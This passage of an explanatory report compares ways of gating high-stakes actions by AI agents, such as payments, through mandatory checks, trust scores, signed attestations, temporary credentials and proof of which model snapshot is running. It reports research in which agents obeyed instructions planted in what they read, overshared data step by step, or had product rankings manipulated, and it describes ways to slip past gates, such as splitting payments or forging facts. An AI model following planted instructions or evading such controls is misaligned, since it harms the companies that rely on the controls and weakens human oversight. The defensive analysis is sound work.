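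Even that version responds only to failures that someone detects, and in Zagarella's sequence, verification comes after execution. This works well for refunds, because a company can recover from one bad refund and learn from it, but with an irrevocable transfer of 2 million euros, the requirement would rise only after the money was lost. An attacker who can insert false passes into the record can also give an agent autonomy it hasn't earned. Zagarella therefore has the controller verify the signed chain of records first and, if that check fails, treat every test in the chain as a failure.

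Some evidence suggests that checking everything indefinitely has drawbacks. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how often AI agents paid to verify their teammates' work. Most of the pattern resembles the control law: the agents checked less once a teammate had a good record, resumed checking after a single failure, and then took longer to cut back again. Agents that kept verifying everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. But more indecision is acceptable in a gate that protects a bank account than in an agent working to a deadline.

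### Autonomy earned through a score

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a design that scores an agent's track record from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. The score determines the agent's tier.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
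|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | Write as well, with human approval of high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with review only afterwards |

Every agent starts in T1, however well it did in testing. The promotion threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier, and an agent has to stay above it for the whole window to move up. It moves down as soon as its score falls to the bottom of its tier's range. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

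A weighted average alone would be dangerous. An agent that scored 0 on safety and 100 on everything else would get 80 points, enough for the trusted tier. AWS prevents this with a separate minimum for safety, which is "never averaged away" by good results elsewhere. Even this score-based system therefore has a mandatory check for what its designers cared about most. Accuracy has no such minimum. An agent that got every task wrong but was otherwise perfect would score 75, one point too few to enter T3 but enough to stay there. Such an agent is unlikely to exist, but less extreme cases could.

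Unlike most designs, this one takes calibration into account. Before each tool call, the system compares the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy, and it penalizes overconfident failures at twice the normal rate. But good calibration isn't required, because a poorly calibrated agent can still keep its tier by doing well on the other measures.

The score also belongs to the agent, not to the model snapshot. In the earlier example, the company's alias moved from snapshot A to snapshot B on Tuesday night. B would start Wednesday with A's score, and after B's first ten actions, 40 of the 50 actions behind the score would still be A's. AWS recognises that an agent can be accurate one day and wrong the next after a model update. Its release process retests an agent whenever the customer changes the prompt, configuration or tools, but a provider can repoint an alias without changing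 any of these on the customer's side.

Earned autonomy depends on an identity check more than its supporters usually acknowledge. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) addresses this with a design that counts only evidence that still applies to the current system. If a change of model undermines the evidence, the agent's authority shrinks until new evidence restores it, and it can never exceed a ceiling set by the responsible person. Authority can also shrink when the model stays the same, for example if a market crash means that the conditions in which a trading agent was tested no longer hold. Shajari tested the design only in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker.

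Designers also disagree about who may grant a promotion. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), each skill has its own trust level, which a fixed program may lower but only a human can raise. Legal commitments and refunds above a set amount stay behind a gate no matter how much trust the agent has earned elsewhere. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) requires a human's authorization and evidence that people now rarely correct the agent's work and do so less often than they did three evaluation windows earlier. Taken literally, the last condition would bar the promotion of an agent that had never needed a correction, because its correction rate could not fall below zero.

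Weber and Taneja point out a more serious problem, which is that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped looking. They recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Any system that promotes agents based on human corrections needs a similar test, because people are likely to check an agent less carefully as it improves.

Microsoft's version has been in public preview since April 2026. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that decays unless the agent keeps earning it. The toolkit automatically restricts an agent once more than 1% of its actions violate policy. By default, an agent with at least 900 points has full system access and can modify policies. The Runtime Assurance Contract, by contrast, never lets a learned component change its own limits. Customers can reconfigure the toolkit's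 tiers and should do so for payments.

Few organisations seem to be rushing to reach the top tiers. In a post for public-sector customers, AWS places most production systems in "supervised autonomy", a level between human approval of everything and full independence, and expects them to stay there for a long time.

### Whether a good result may offset a failed check

All of these designs grade something, but only some let a good result on one check offset a bad result on another. Zabolotnii examined this offsetting using the software vendor's example mentioned earlier, which has weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. Each failed check adds its weight to the score, and the system refuses when the total reaches 0.6. Suppose a company assigned these weights, in order, to its identity, calibration and permission checks.

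| Failed checks | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | 0.25 | Allowed |
| Calibration | 0.30 | Allowed |
| Identity | 0.45 | Allowed |
| Calibration and permission | 0.55 | Allowed |
| Identity and permission | 0.70 | Refused |
| Identity and calibration | 0.75 | Refused |
| All three | 1.00 | Refused |

The gate allows an action after any single failure, and after one of the three possible pairs of failures. A model without a calibration record could pay from an account it has no right to use.

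The obvious repair is to lower the threshold, and Zabolotnii proves how far it has to go. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of check *i*, and let *mᵢ* be 1 if the check fails and 0 if it passes. The gate refuses when the sum of all the *wᵢmᵢ* is at least τ (tau), the threshold. The proof makes four assumptions:

- All the weights and the threshold are positive.
- Each signal is exactly 0 or 1.
- The score and the conjunction (the rule that every check must pass) use the same detectors.
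- For each check, there is at least one case that fails that check and no other.

Under these assumptions, the score and the conjunction agree on every case if and only if τ is no greater than the smallest weight.

If no check fails, the sum is 0, which is below τ, so both rules allow the action. If at least one check fails, the sum is at least the smallest weight, so when τ is no greater than that weight, both rules block the action. Conversely, suppose τ is greater than some weight *wⱼ*. If only check *j* fails, the sum is *wⱼ*, so the score allows the action while the conjunction blocks it.

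With the example weights, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or lower. The weights then no longer affect any decision, because one failure of any kind is enough. A score tuned this way is equivalent to requiring every check to pass, but it takes extra arithmetic, and the company could break the equivalence by accident. If it later added a fourth check with a weight of 0.10 and left the threshold at 0.25, a failure of the new check alone would not reach the threshold.

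### What happened in the tests

Zabolotnii also compared the rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. Half were legitimate changes. The other 87 contained faults, such as writing outside the permitted folder, hiding a password in the code or disabling a test. The correct decision was to block 63 of these and send the other 24 to a human reviewer. The comparison included a basic permission check, which looked only at the declared file path and the format of the change.

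| Rule | Allowed, of 63 to block | Allowed, of 24 to review | Refused, of 87 legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Score tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Conjunction | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Permission check only | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The example settings caught seven faulty changes, all of which triggered two signals at once. As the proof implies, the tuned score made the same decisions as the conjunction in every case, including both wrong refusals. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, and 30 of them matched the conjunction. That proportion depends on which combinations one tries, so it doesn't show that about a quarter of real scoring systems are safe.

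The zeros in the table come from a rerun. On the first run, the conjunction and the tuned score each allowed seven of the 24 cases that needed review. Zabolotnii then improved the detectors and ran the same cases again, so the zeros show only how well the detectors handle faults that their author had already seen.

To get a fairer estimate, Zabolotnii had OpenAI's Codex write 124 new cases. Codex knew the policy and the purpose of the three gates but had not seen the gates or the earlier cases. As noted earlier, the conjunction allowed 35 of the 79 faulty changes in this new set. The tuned score allowed the same 35, and the example score allowed 78.

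Zabolotnii then examined each of the 35 cases that got through. Two did so only because the test set-up had not created a link on disk. Eleven contained dummy passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose, and six weakened a test in a way that the detector was never meant to catch. That left 16 real misses out of 62 cases within the detectors' scope, or 26%. Eight of the misses switched off tests in ways the detector didn't recognise, seven hid passwords in unusual places, and one disguised a file path with special characters. Probably the most useful result for a company deciding where to spend its effort is that, once the threshold is low enough, further gains come from better detectors rather than changes to the formula.

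A last test compared the full Runtime Assurance Contract with a strong competitor, a separately written program that also tracked versions, approvals, deadlines and reviewers' capacity. After Zabolotnii froze both programs, a language model wrote 24 episodes about merging code, with 72 attempted actions. Two other language model sessions labelled each attempt without seeing what the programs had done. They agreed on all 72 labels (30 allow, 30 review and 12 block), and both programs matched every one.

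The contract therefore showed no advantage over an ordinary program with the same information. The test was also fairly easy, because the judges had the same written policy that the programs implemented, and no episode required a program to delay an action because no reviewer was available.

None of these tests involved payments, medication, model identity or calibration. They also didn't measure the problems refusals cause in practice, such as delayed work or overloaded reviewers, which supporters of graded assurance expect it to reduce. Outsiders can't rerun the first two comparisons because the gate's code is private. Every signal was either 0 or 1, so neither the tests nor the proof shows what happens when signals are noisy or continuous.

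### When a good result should offset a bad one

Adding up evidence from noisy signals has an established theoretical basis. Engineers have studied how to combine reports from unreliable sensors for decades. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) surveys their methods, which include requiring all sensors to agree, acting on any single alarm, taking a majority vote and applying the Chair–Varshney rule, a weighted sum. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), this rule is optimal if the sensors' decisions are conditionally independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated. The designer also has to know how reliable each sensor is, how common the event is and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

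Suppose 1% of a company's payment requests are fraudulent. One detector flags 60% of the fraudulent requests and 20% of the genuine ones. A better detector flags 90% of the fraudulent requests and 5% of the genuine ones. If the gate refused a payment whenever either detector raised an alarm, it would refuse 24% of the genuine payments. Now suppose the first detector flags a payment and the better one does not. The odds that the payment is fraudulent are:

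(1 / 99) × (0.60 / 0.20) × (0.10 / 0.95) ≈ 0.0032

The probability is about 0.3%, lower than the 1% before either detector ran, because the good result is stronger evidence than the alarm.

The company's next step should depend on the amount. If a fraudulent payment is a total loss, the expected loss is about 1.60 euros on a payment of 500 euros, which doesn't justify ten minutes of a manager's time, but about 6,400 euros on a payment of 2 million euros. A well-designed score therefore becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Even if neither detector had raised an alarm, the expected loss on the larger payment would be over 1,000 euros, so no result from these two detectors is good enough to skip a manager's review of a payment that large.

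This calculation doesn't work when the identity check fails, because each signal has to be separate evidence about the same payment, and a calibration record for the wrong snapshot isn't evidence about that payment. But if the identity check is only uncertain, a company could reasonably accept some doubt about which snapshot is issuing a 40-euro refund.

Calibration suits grading much better because it is a matter of degree. A company might accept a gap of ten percentage points between confidence and accuracy for small refunds, but only two for large transfers. It could still make the check mandatory at each level, so a model with a gap of five points could issue small refunds but not send large transfers.

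Grading also lets snapshot B build the record it lacks. The company could approve B's identity, start it on small, recallable payments, and give it more autonomy as its record grows. But even a thousand good refunds would be weak evidence that B can be trusted with 2 million euros.

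## The case for checking the action and not the model

Mandatory checks and graded assurance both rely partly on evidence about the model or the agent. Other designers would base the decision on the action instead. A verified, well-calibrated model can still accept a forged invoice, so these designers would let an agent pay only after independent sources have confirmed the facts that make the payment correct. In the purest version, the gate's decision doesn't depend on which model made the request.

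*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for checking the action rather than the model. Defamatory text is harmful whoever asked for it, so software can in principle detect it from the text alone. But the command delete_user(7731) looks the same whether an administrator requested it or an attacker planted it in a document. Its safety depends on what the user authorized and where the instruction came from, and the model's output shows neither.

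Ordinary permissions can allow actions that aren't justified. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a set amount. That permission covers every refund below the limit, including one to a customer who returned nothing.

### Signed evidence for one action

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) starts from how institutions control doctors, judges and financial officers. Institutions require a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence before a doctor can prescribe a controlled drug, but they rarely monitor the doctor's reasoning.

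Salfeld-Nebgen's version for AI agents is called institutional attestation. The attestations here are signed statements about facts in the world, not about which software is running. The agent can plan however it likes, but it has no power to carry out a high-stakes action itself. It has to go through four steps:

1. The agent declares the action it intends to take. The gate issues a random identifier for that intent and lists the evidence it requires.
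2. The agent collects a signed statement for each precondition, each from a separate source. Every statement includes the intent's identifier and an expiry time.
3. The gate verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that nothing is missing, and applies a fixed policy to the facts.
4. If the policy permits the action, the gate carries it out or issues a narrow permit for it, and records the decision. Otherwise it refuses.

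The agent delivers the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys. Each source signs the identifier along with its statement, so the gate rejects a statement collected for a different action, even if the statement is true. The expiry time limits how long a fact can go unchecked, although a licence can still be revoked in the minutes between the check and the action.

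In one example, an agent wants to release new software. A test system, a code-review system and a security scanner each sign a statement. The policy requires that all tests pass and cover at least 80% of the code, that two people have approved the change, and that no review comments or serious vulnerabilities remain. The same conditions apply whether the agent uses a weak model or an excellent one.

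Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept but reports no experiments. The design also relies heavily on its sources being accurate, because the gate can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true.

### Authority that lasts for one decision

Under ordinary access control, an agent has standing permissions that it uses whenever it acts. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, He and Yu (2026) instead describe proof-derived authorization, in which each approved decision creates its own temporary authority. The agent's identity is only "metadata for the decision, not the source of authority."

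Suppose an agent proposes shutting down a cloud server. The system first compiles a record of the change, the server's current state, the policies that apply, the risk, and the most authority an approval could grant. He and Yu call this record a Justification Proof, though it isn't a mathematical proof. Seven evaluators of five kinds then examine it, including policy checkers, a simulator and a link to a human reviewer. If enough of them approve, the system issues a credential that can shut down that one server, typically within five minutes.

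He and Yu tested this on 10,000 synthetic requests, of which 2,400 were unsafe. Their system blocked or escalated every unsafe request. A simpler policy check, which left the agent with its standing permissions, let through 336 of them, or 14%, because it relied on stale or incomplete information. An agent could change 450 resources on average with standing permissions, but only one resource with a temporary credential. The system also refused all 300 attempts to use a credential after it had expired or for a different action or resource. When He and Yu removed the temporary credentials and kept the rest of the system, all 300 attempts could go ahead.

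The researchers chose both the faults and the rules, so the perfect score shows that the system enforced its rules, not that the rules would suit real requests. Having several evaluators also helps less if they share a source. If a supplier register lists the wrong account number, three evaluators that all rely on it will approve that number.

Voting creates another problem because the other evaluators can outvote one that objects. A high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator, and one objection can't block it unless that evaluator has a veto or the company treats a single objection as decisive. A company using this for payments should give a veto to the evaluator that looks for the manager's approval. Otherwise, the other evaluators' approvals could make up for the manager's missing approval, which is what advocates of mandatory checks want to prevent.

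*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) also proposes authority for one exact action, but on top of ordinary permissions, which it considers still necessary.

### Hiding the payment tool

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, intervene before the agent requests anything. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, hides dangerous tools from the agent until it needs them and trusted conditions hold. Each tool has a risk level and a list of facts that must be established before the agent can see it. For example, transfer_funds requires the fact payment_confirmed, which only a trusted step such as confirm_payment can set. Text in an e-mail can't set it. If no trusted step can supply a missing fact, the tool stays hidden.

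The researchers planted instructions to send, share or delete something in material that agents read. Seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon each faced 240 such attempts. When the agents could see any tool needed for the next step, 25% of the attempts led to the dangerous call. When a risky tool also required trusted facts, none of the attempts did, and the agents still completed every task that legitimately needed a risky tool.

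All seven models had the same two rates, largely because of how the researchers built the test. A dangerous tool offered a shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks, which matches the 25% rate. Where the interface allowed it, the test also forced the model to call one of the visible tools, which left it little chance to refuse. The 0% rate is more informative because a model can't call a tool it doesn't have, whichever model is running.

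The method depends on the facts being genuine. In a separate test with a scripted agent that obeyed any planted instruction it could, the rate rose from zero back to 25% once attackers could forge the required facts. The method also doesn't check the details the agent enters after a tool becomes available. Once someone has confirmed a payment, the agent could still enter the wrong account number, so a company would need another control to catch that error.

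### The 2-million-euro payment with no model check

In the running example, the manager approves the payment on Monday, and snapshot B replaces snapshot A before the payment falls due on Wednesday. Suppose the company uses institutional attestation and doesn't check the model at all. On Monday the agent declares the payment, including the supplier's account, and the gate requires three signed statements:

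- The purchasing system confirms that the invoice matches an order and a delivery.
- The supplier register confirms the account number.
- The approval system confirms that the manager approved this payment.

The approval is valid for three days and the other two statements for five minutes. On Wednesday, B collects the two short-lived statements and submits all three under Monday's intent. All three are valid, so the payment goes out.

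Both mandatory-check designs described earlier could have blocked this payment because the model had changed. Supporters of checking the action would call that a false alarm, because the company owed the money and B sent the right amount to the right account.

The same gate would give these results if something did go wrong:

| What goes wrong | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal sends an invoice for goods nobody ordered | Blocked | The purchasing system finds no matching order |
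| The manager has not approved the payment | Blocked | A required statement is missing |
| The agent reuses the approval for an earlier payment | Blocked | The approval has a different intent's identifier |
| A criminal has changed the account number in the supplier register | Paid | The register signs the false number |
| The supplier charges more than the contract allows, and the order repeats the error | Paid | No source compares the price with the contract |
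| The agent splits the sum into 40 payments of 50,000 euros, below the limit for approval | Paid | Each payment passes on its own |

A false entry in the supplier register is a realistic threat, because criminals often pose as a supplier and ask staff to update its bank details. This is a form of business email compromise, which accounted for $3 billion of reported losses in 2025 according to IC3, the FBI's centre for internet crime reports. The company could require a second statement from an employee who has called the supplier on the phone number in the original contract. Checking the model would not help, since A and B would both find the same false bank details in the register.

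The gate can work without checking the model only if the model doesn't supply the facts. If a language model extracts the facts from a scanned approval form, that model's errors matter. *Probabilistic Sensing, Deterministic Authority* (2026) reports tests of two models used this way. One of them failed a calibration test, but across 4,200 verdicts, every reading error that changed a verdict made it stricter, so none turned a refusal into an approval. Those verdicts depended on a model's reading of only one field, so a company would have to repeat the test on its own forms.

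### Bad choices within the limits

None of the three signed statements shows whether the agent made a good choice. The agent might pick the more expensive of two approved suppliers, or pay an invoice two months early and leave the company short of cash. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) covers a related problem, in which an authorized party overcharges, bills twice or splits a sum to stay below a limit. Identity signals don't help detect this, because the party that holds the credential is the one it was issued to.

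Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which covers online shopping, has this strength and this weakness. The merchant signs the contents of a checkout. The customer then either signs a mandate tied to that exact checkout or sets constraints in advance and lets the agent sign. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code, not a language model, to do the validation. The required checks don't include the model's version or calibration.

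Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and planted instructions in the content it read. They manipulated its product ranking every time. A customer who approves the top result pays exactly the amount shown for the item shown, but an attacker has influenced which item ranked first.

AP2 is still at an early stage. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body for authentication standards, announced in April that it would develop specifications for agent payments from contributions by Google and Mastercard. In July, *AP2*, a documentation page from the software vendor Lumar, described adoption as "early pilots".

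Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the signed evidence doesn't reveal the purpose of an action but points out that human institutions have the same gap. A doctor, for example, can write a valid prescription for an improper reason. Salfeld-Nebgen suggests human review of new or unusual cases. Supporters could add that a calibration check wouldn't identify the bad choice either.

That reply works for a single payment but not for deciding whether to let an agent choose suppliers at all. For that, the company needs to know how often the agent chooses badly, which it can learn only from evidence about the model and its configuration.

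### Many permitted steps

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) both argue that a gate should judge an action in light of everything that came before it. Human approval is not a complete safeguard, because an attacker can lead an agent to the approval point through steps that look harmless.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a calendar assistant. Each disclosure was permitted on its own, but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to share. An agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B shared too much in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each step with the agent's declared purpose only reduced that to 20. A guard that tracked the running total reduced it to zero without blocking any legitimate runs.

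The same remedy works for the 40 small payments. If the company requires a manager's approval once unapproved payments to a supplier exceed 100,000 euros in a week, the gate will let two payments of 50,000 euros through and hold the third. *ActWithin* (2026) similarly bounds the total amount that could be paid wrongly across a batch of delegated payments.

Running totals miss some problems. Suppose an assistant may tell people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. The assistant offers one free slot when the user has an ordinary meeting, and a different slot when the meeting is a confidential interview but everything else is the same. Each offer is acceptable on its own, and only comparing them reveals that the confidential reason affected the choice.

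Pandey and colleagues prove that a gate with access to only one run at a time can't detect this kind of violation without false alarms. Each run complies with the rule on its own, so a gate that never blocks a compliant run can't block any of them, however good its software is.

Defenders can avoid the problem by keeping the confidential reason from the agent, but then the agent can't use it for anything helpful. Otherwise, someone has to compare runs or accept false alarms. Pandey and colleagues compared paired cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leaks in 80 episodes, so the leak rate is at most 3.7% with 95% confidence. This result applies only to that model, so a company that relies on such a test still needs an identity check in case another model replaces it.

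### Separate duties for the action and the model

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, keep both kinds of control but assign them to different parts of the organization. An agent can propose a financial action but never has the authority to execute it. It submits a structured request with the amount, recipient, payment route and other details, along with the versions of the model and data it used. Independent software with fixed rules then either refuses the request, with a reason code, or issues a token. The system that sends the money applies a second test:

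Execute = [token is authentic] ∧ [token matches this exact request] ∧ [token has not expired] ∧ [token is unused]

If the agent changes the account number after approval, the request no longer matches the token and the payment fails. This check closes the gap in risk-aware causal gating.

The researchers compared three set-ups on 36 constructed attacks across four areas of finance. When the agent had direct access to the payment system, all 36 attacks succeeded. When the software around the agent checked requests in advance but issued no token, 20 succeeded, including every attempt to change the recipient, change the payment route or reuse an approval. The full design blocked all 36 attacks and accepted all eight legitimate requests. The test used fixed cases and no live model, so it shows that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it would stop real attacks.

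Under this design, a change of model can trigger a new review, but an independent validation team decides whether the model is fit for its job. The checks at the moment of action vary by task. For loans, they include whether the model and its version have been approved. For treasury payments, they cover the mandate, cash limit, bank, beneficiary and sanctions, but not the model. This division makes sense if a lending model helps decide who gets credit while a payment agent only settles an invoice that others have verified. It makes less sense if the payment agent also chooses the supplier.

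Other designs combine the two approaches in a single decision. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes one cryptographic proof that covers the agent, the exact request, its context and the policy. In Shajari's design, evidence about the agent sets its current limits, and each action still needs its own authorization. If a trading agent's limit shrinks while an approved order is queued, the gate rejects the order and requires a new decision. Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract requires both an eligible model and complete evidence for the action.

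Under institutional attestation, a company could add another precondition, a signed statement that snapshot A is running in the approved configuration. The statement would be tied to the same intent as the invoice and the approval. On Wednesday it would be missing, so the payment would wait. The statement is worth requiring mainly when the agent itself chooses the supplier or the dose. For a rented model, the company would also need a signer who can tell which snapshot is running.

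## Can anyone prove which model is acting?

A gate can only require a signed statement that snapshot A is running if someone can confirm it. A company that runs the model itself can check the files, but one that rents it has to rely on the provider's word, evidence from the provider's hardware, a mathematical proof, or what it can infer from the model's answers. Any evidence stronger than inference requires the provider's cooperation.

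### When the company holds the weights

The simplest identity check compares hashes. The company stores a hash of the weights when it approves a model, and later hashes the copy it is about to use. With a hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, describes how to hash models of different sizes. For a small model, the operator hashes all the weights at once in a fixed order. For a large one, the operator hashes each layer separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. This final hash changes if any layer changes, and the operator can use the stored layer hashes to find which one changed.

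A matching hash would not have helped the hospital in the earlier example, because it tested and ran the same altered copy. A signature would have exposed the alteration. The developer signs the hash of the original weights with a private key, and the hospital checks the signature with the developer's public key. The altered file's hash would not match the signed one. A signature doesn't show that the model is good, or that nobody tampered with it before the developer signed.

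Many operators also quantize a model before using it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. The quantized file has a new hash that the original signature doesn't cover. Sharif proposes a second signed record that links the quantized file to the original and lists the rounding error in each layer. An unusually large error in one layer could indicate tampering.

A valid signature covers a file, but the model that acts is a copy in a server's memory, and the two can differ for ordinary reasons. If an engineer replaces the file without restarting the server, the new file passes the check while the old model keeps answering. A setting may also make the server load the model from a different folder than the one the check reads. The company also has to check every machine, as Knight Capital had to with its eight servers.

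The program that loads the weights can reduce this risk by hashing the exact bytes it loads and sending the hash to the gate. But the gate is still relying on the server's own software. An attacker who controls the server can alter the weights after loading, or make the program send the approved hash regardless of which model it runs.

### A signed claim from the provider

A company that rents a model can't check its identity by hashing the model file, because it doesn't have the file. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August, proposes that the provider instead sign every response with a nine-field seal. The idea comes from e-mail, where mail servers sign messages so that recipients can detect forgeries.

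| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| register-entry | The provider's entry in a signed register | Must match the provider the customer meant to contact |
| selector | Which of the provider's keys signed | Lets the provider replace keys one at a time |
| alg | The signature algorithm | Must agree with the key |
| model | The model that the provider says produced the response | The claim that a gate can compare with its approved snapshot |
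| provider | The provider's name | Must match the register |
| exchange-id | A random value that the customer sent with the request | Exposes a replayed response |
| request-digest | A hash of the request as the provider received it | Reveals whether someone changed the request on the way |
| signed-at | The time of signing | Exposes an old seal; the suggested limit is five minutes |
| signature | A signature over the other fields and the response | Exposes any change to them |

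The register lists each provider's models, keys and endpoints (the addresses where it serves models). It also records whether the provider has promised to seal every response. If it has, a missing seal counts as a failure, so an attacker gains nothing by removing one.

This works well against a dishonest middleman. Suppose the company asks a router for snapshot A, but the router forwards the request to a cheaper model. The router can't forge a seal without the provider's key, so it can only remove the seal, which the gate detects, or pass on the genuine one, which contains the cheaper model's name.

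The gate still has to check that name, because the draft's verification steps confirm that the register lists the model but don't compare it with the one the customer wanted. Flores recommends that providers name a fixed snapshot but doesn't require it. If a provider registers an alias instead, its seals look the same after the alias moves from model A to model B.

A dishonest provider is a bigger problem because, as Flores acknowledges, it can run one model, sign the name of another and produce "a cryptographically valid seal carrying a false claim." The seal proves that the provider made the claim, and the customer can keep it as evidence for a later dispute. That may deter lying, but it doesn't help the gate detect a lie before the payment is sent.

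When a provider streams a response, sending it piece by piece as the model writes, the seal covers only the pieces that a published rule selects. Both example rules in the draft select the model's text but leave out the arguments of tool calls. Someone between the provider and the company could therefore change the account number or amount in a payment agent's tool call without invalidating the seal. The seal on an unstreamed response covers the whole body, so a company should use unstreamed responses for payments or ask the provider to publish a rule that includes tool calls.

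None of this is available to buy yet. Flores has released an open-source verifier and tested it with a mock provider, but knows of no real provider that signs its responses. Nobody operates a production register either. Sharif would have the provider sign each output along with a hash of the weights. A hash is more specific than a name, but the provider computes it, so the customer still has to trust the provider.

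### Hardware that reports what it loaded

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that runs software in isolation, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter it. To prove which model is answering, the provider and the customer go through four steps:

1. The provider loads the serving software and the weights into the protected area.
2. The hardware measures what the provider loaded and signs the resulting hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
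3. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those it recorded when it approved the model.
4. The software inside the protected area signs each response with its own key, whose public half is part of the attestation.

The last step ties the evidence to a particular payment. Without it, the attestation shows only that a protected copy of snapshot A exists somewhere, and the provider could send the payment request to B. Sharif's design makes this link with a signed record that connects the response key to the weights and the hardware's report. The link holds only if the key can't leave the protected area. A provider that keeps the key in a separate security module can use that key to sign another model's output.

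The provider doesn't have to reveal its weights, because the customer only compares hashes. Interpreting the hash of the serving software is harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the software needs to be open source so that outsiders can determine what a given hash represents.

Cai and colleagues also measured how much protection slows a model with 8 billion parameters running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. When the server handled one request at a time, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a provider works, it fell from 971 to 943, or less than 3%. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a payment. The largest models run on many chips at once, so these figures may not apply to them.

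The main obstacle is that providers have to offer the service. Trusted hardware also has weaknesses. The customer has to trust the manufacturer's design and keys, flaws in the chip or its firmware can break the isolation, and the provider has physical access to the machine.

An attestation covers only what is inside the protected area. If the provider's gateway adds instructions before the request reaches that area, the measurement of the model stays the same. A signed hash of the request as the model received it would reveal the addition.

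### Proofs of the computation

A zero-knowledge proof of inference could let a customer verify which model produced an answer without trusting the manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each response, it then produces a proof that running those weights on that request gives that answer. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the customer recorded the commitment when testing snapshot A, the provider can't produce a valid proof for an answer from B.

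Cai and colleagues describe the overhead of proving which large language model ran as substantial. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which proposes a more practical audit based on verifiable computation, reports the same problem with earlier methods and adds that they handle only deterministic computations. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and different chips round numbers slightly differently. When Cai and colleagues turned off the random choice and compared several services with their own copies of two open models, none of the outputs for 100 prompts matched exactly. A proof system therefore has to specify the random choices and the rounding as well as the weights.

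High-stakes actions may be the best use for such proofs. Chatbot users can't wait long for each reply, but a company could reasonably spend a few minutes and a few euros on a proof before a transfer of 2 million euros. The company would still need a provider willing to supply the proof.

### Comparing answers from outside

Customers can test a rented model's identity without the provider's help, because models differ in how often they give each possible answer. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked each model thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 37, 42 and 57.

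A hundred answers are much stronger evidence of a model's identity than a single answer of 42. Suppose snapshot A answers 42 in 60 out of 100 tries, and the endpoint under test does so in 35. The auditor pools the 200 answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 100 and recalculates the gap. Fewer than 1 random split in 1,000 produces a gap of 25 or more, so the auditor concludes that the two sources differ. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) framed the question as this kind of statistical comparison of two samples. According to Bruckner, it found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models differed from the original weights.

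If the provider sends only a fifth of requests to the substitute, the expected gap shrinks to 5. More than half of all random splits produce a gap at least that large, so the auditor would need far more answers to detect the substitution.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, get more out of each answer by comparing it with many from a trusted copy. Zhu and colleagues presented the test at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. It has four steps:

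1. The auditor sends a prompt to the endpoint once and to its own copy of the model 100 times.
2. It scores all 101 answers by how predictable its own copy finds the words.
3. It records where the endpoint's answer ranks among the other 100. If 37 of them score lower, the rank is 0.37.
4. It repeats this for 100 prompts and tests whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

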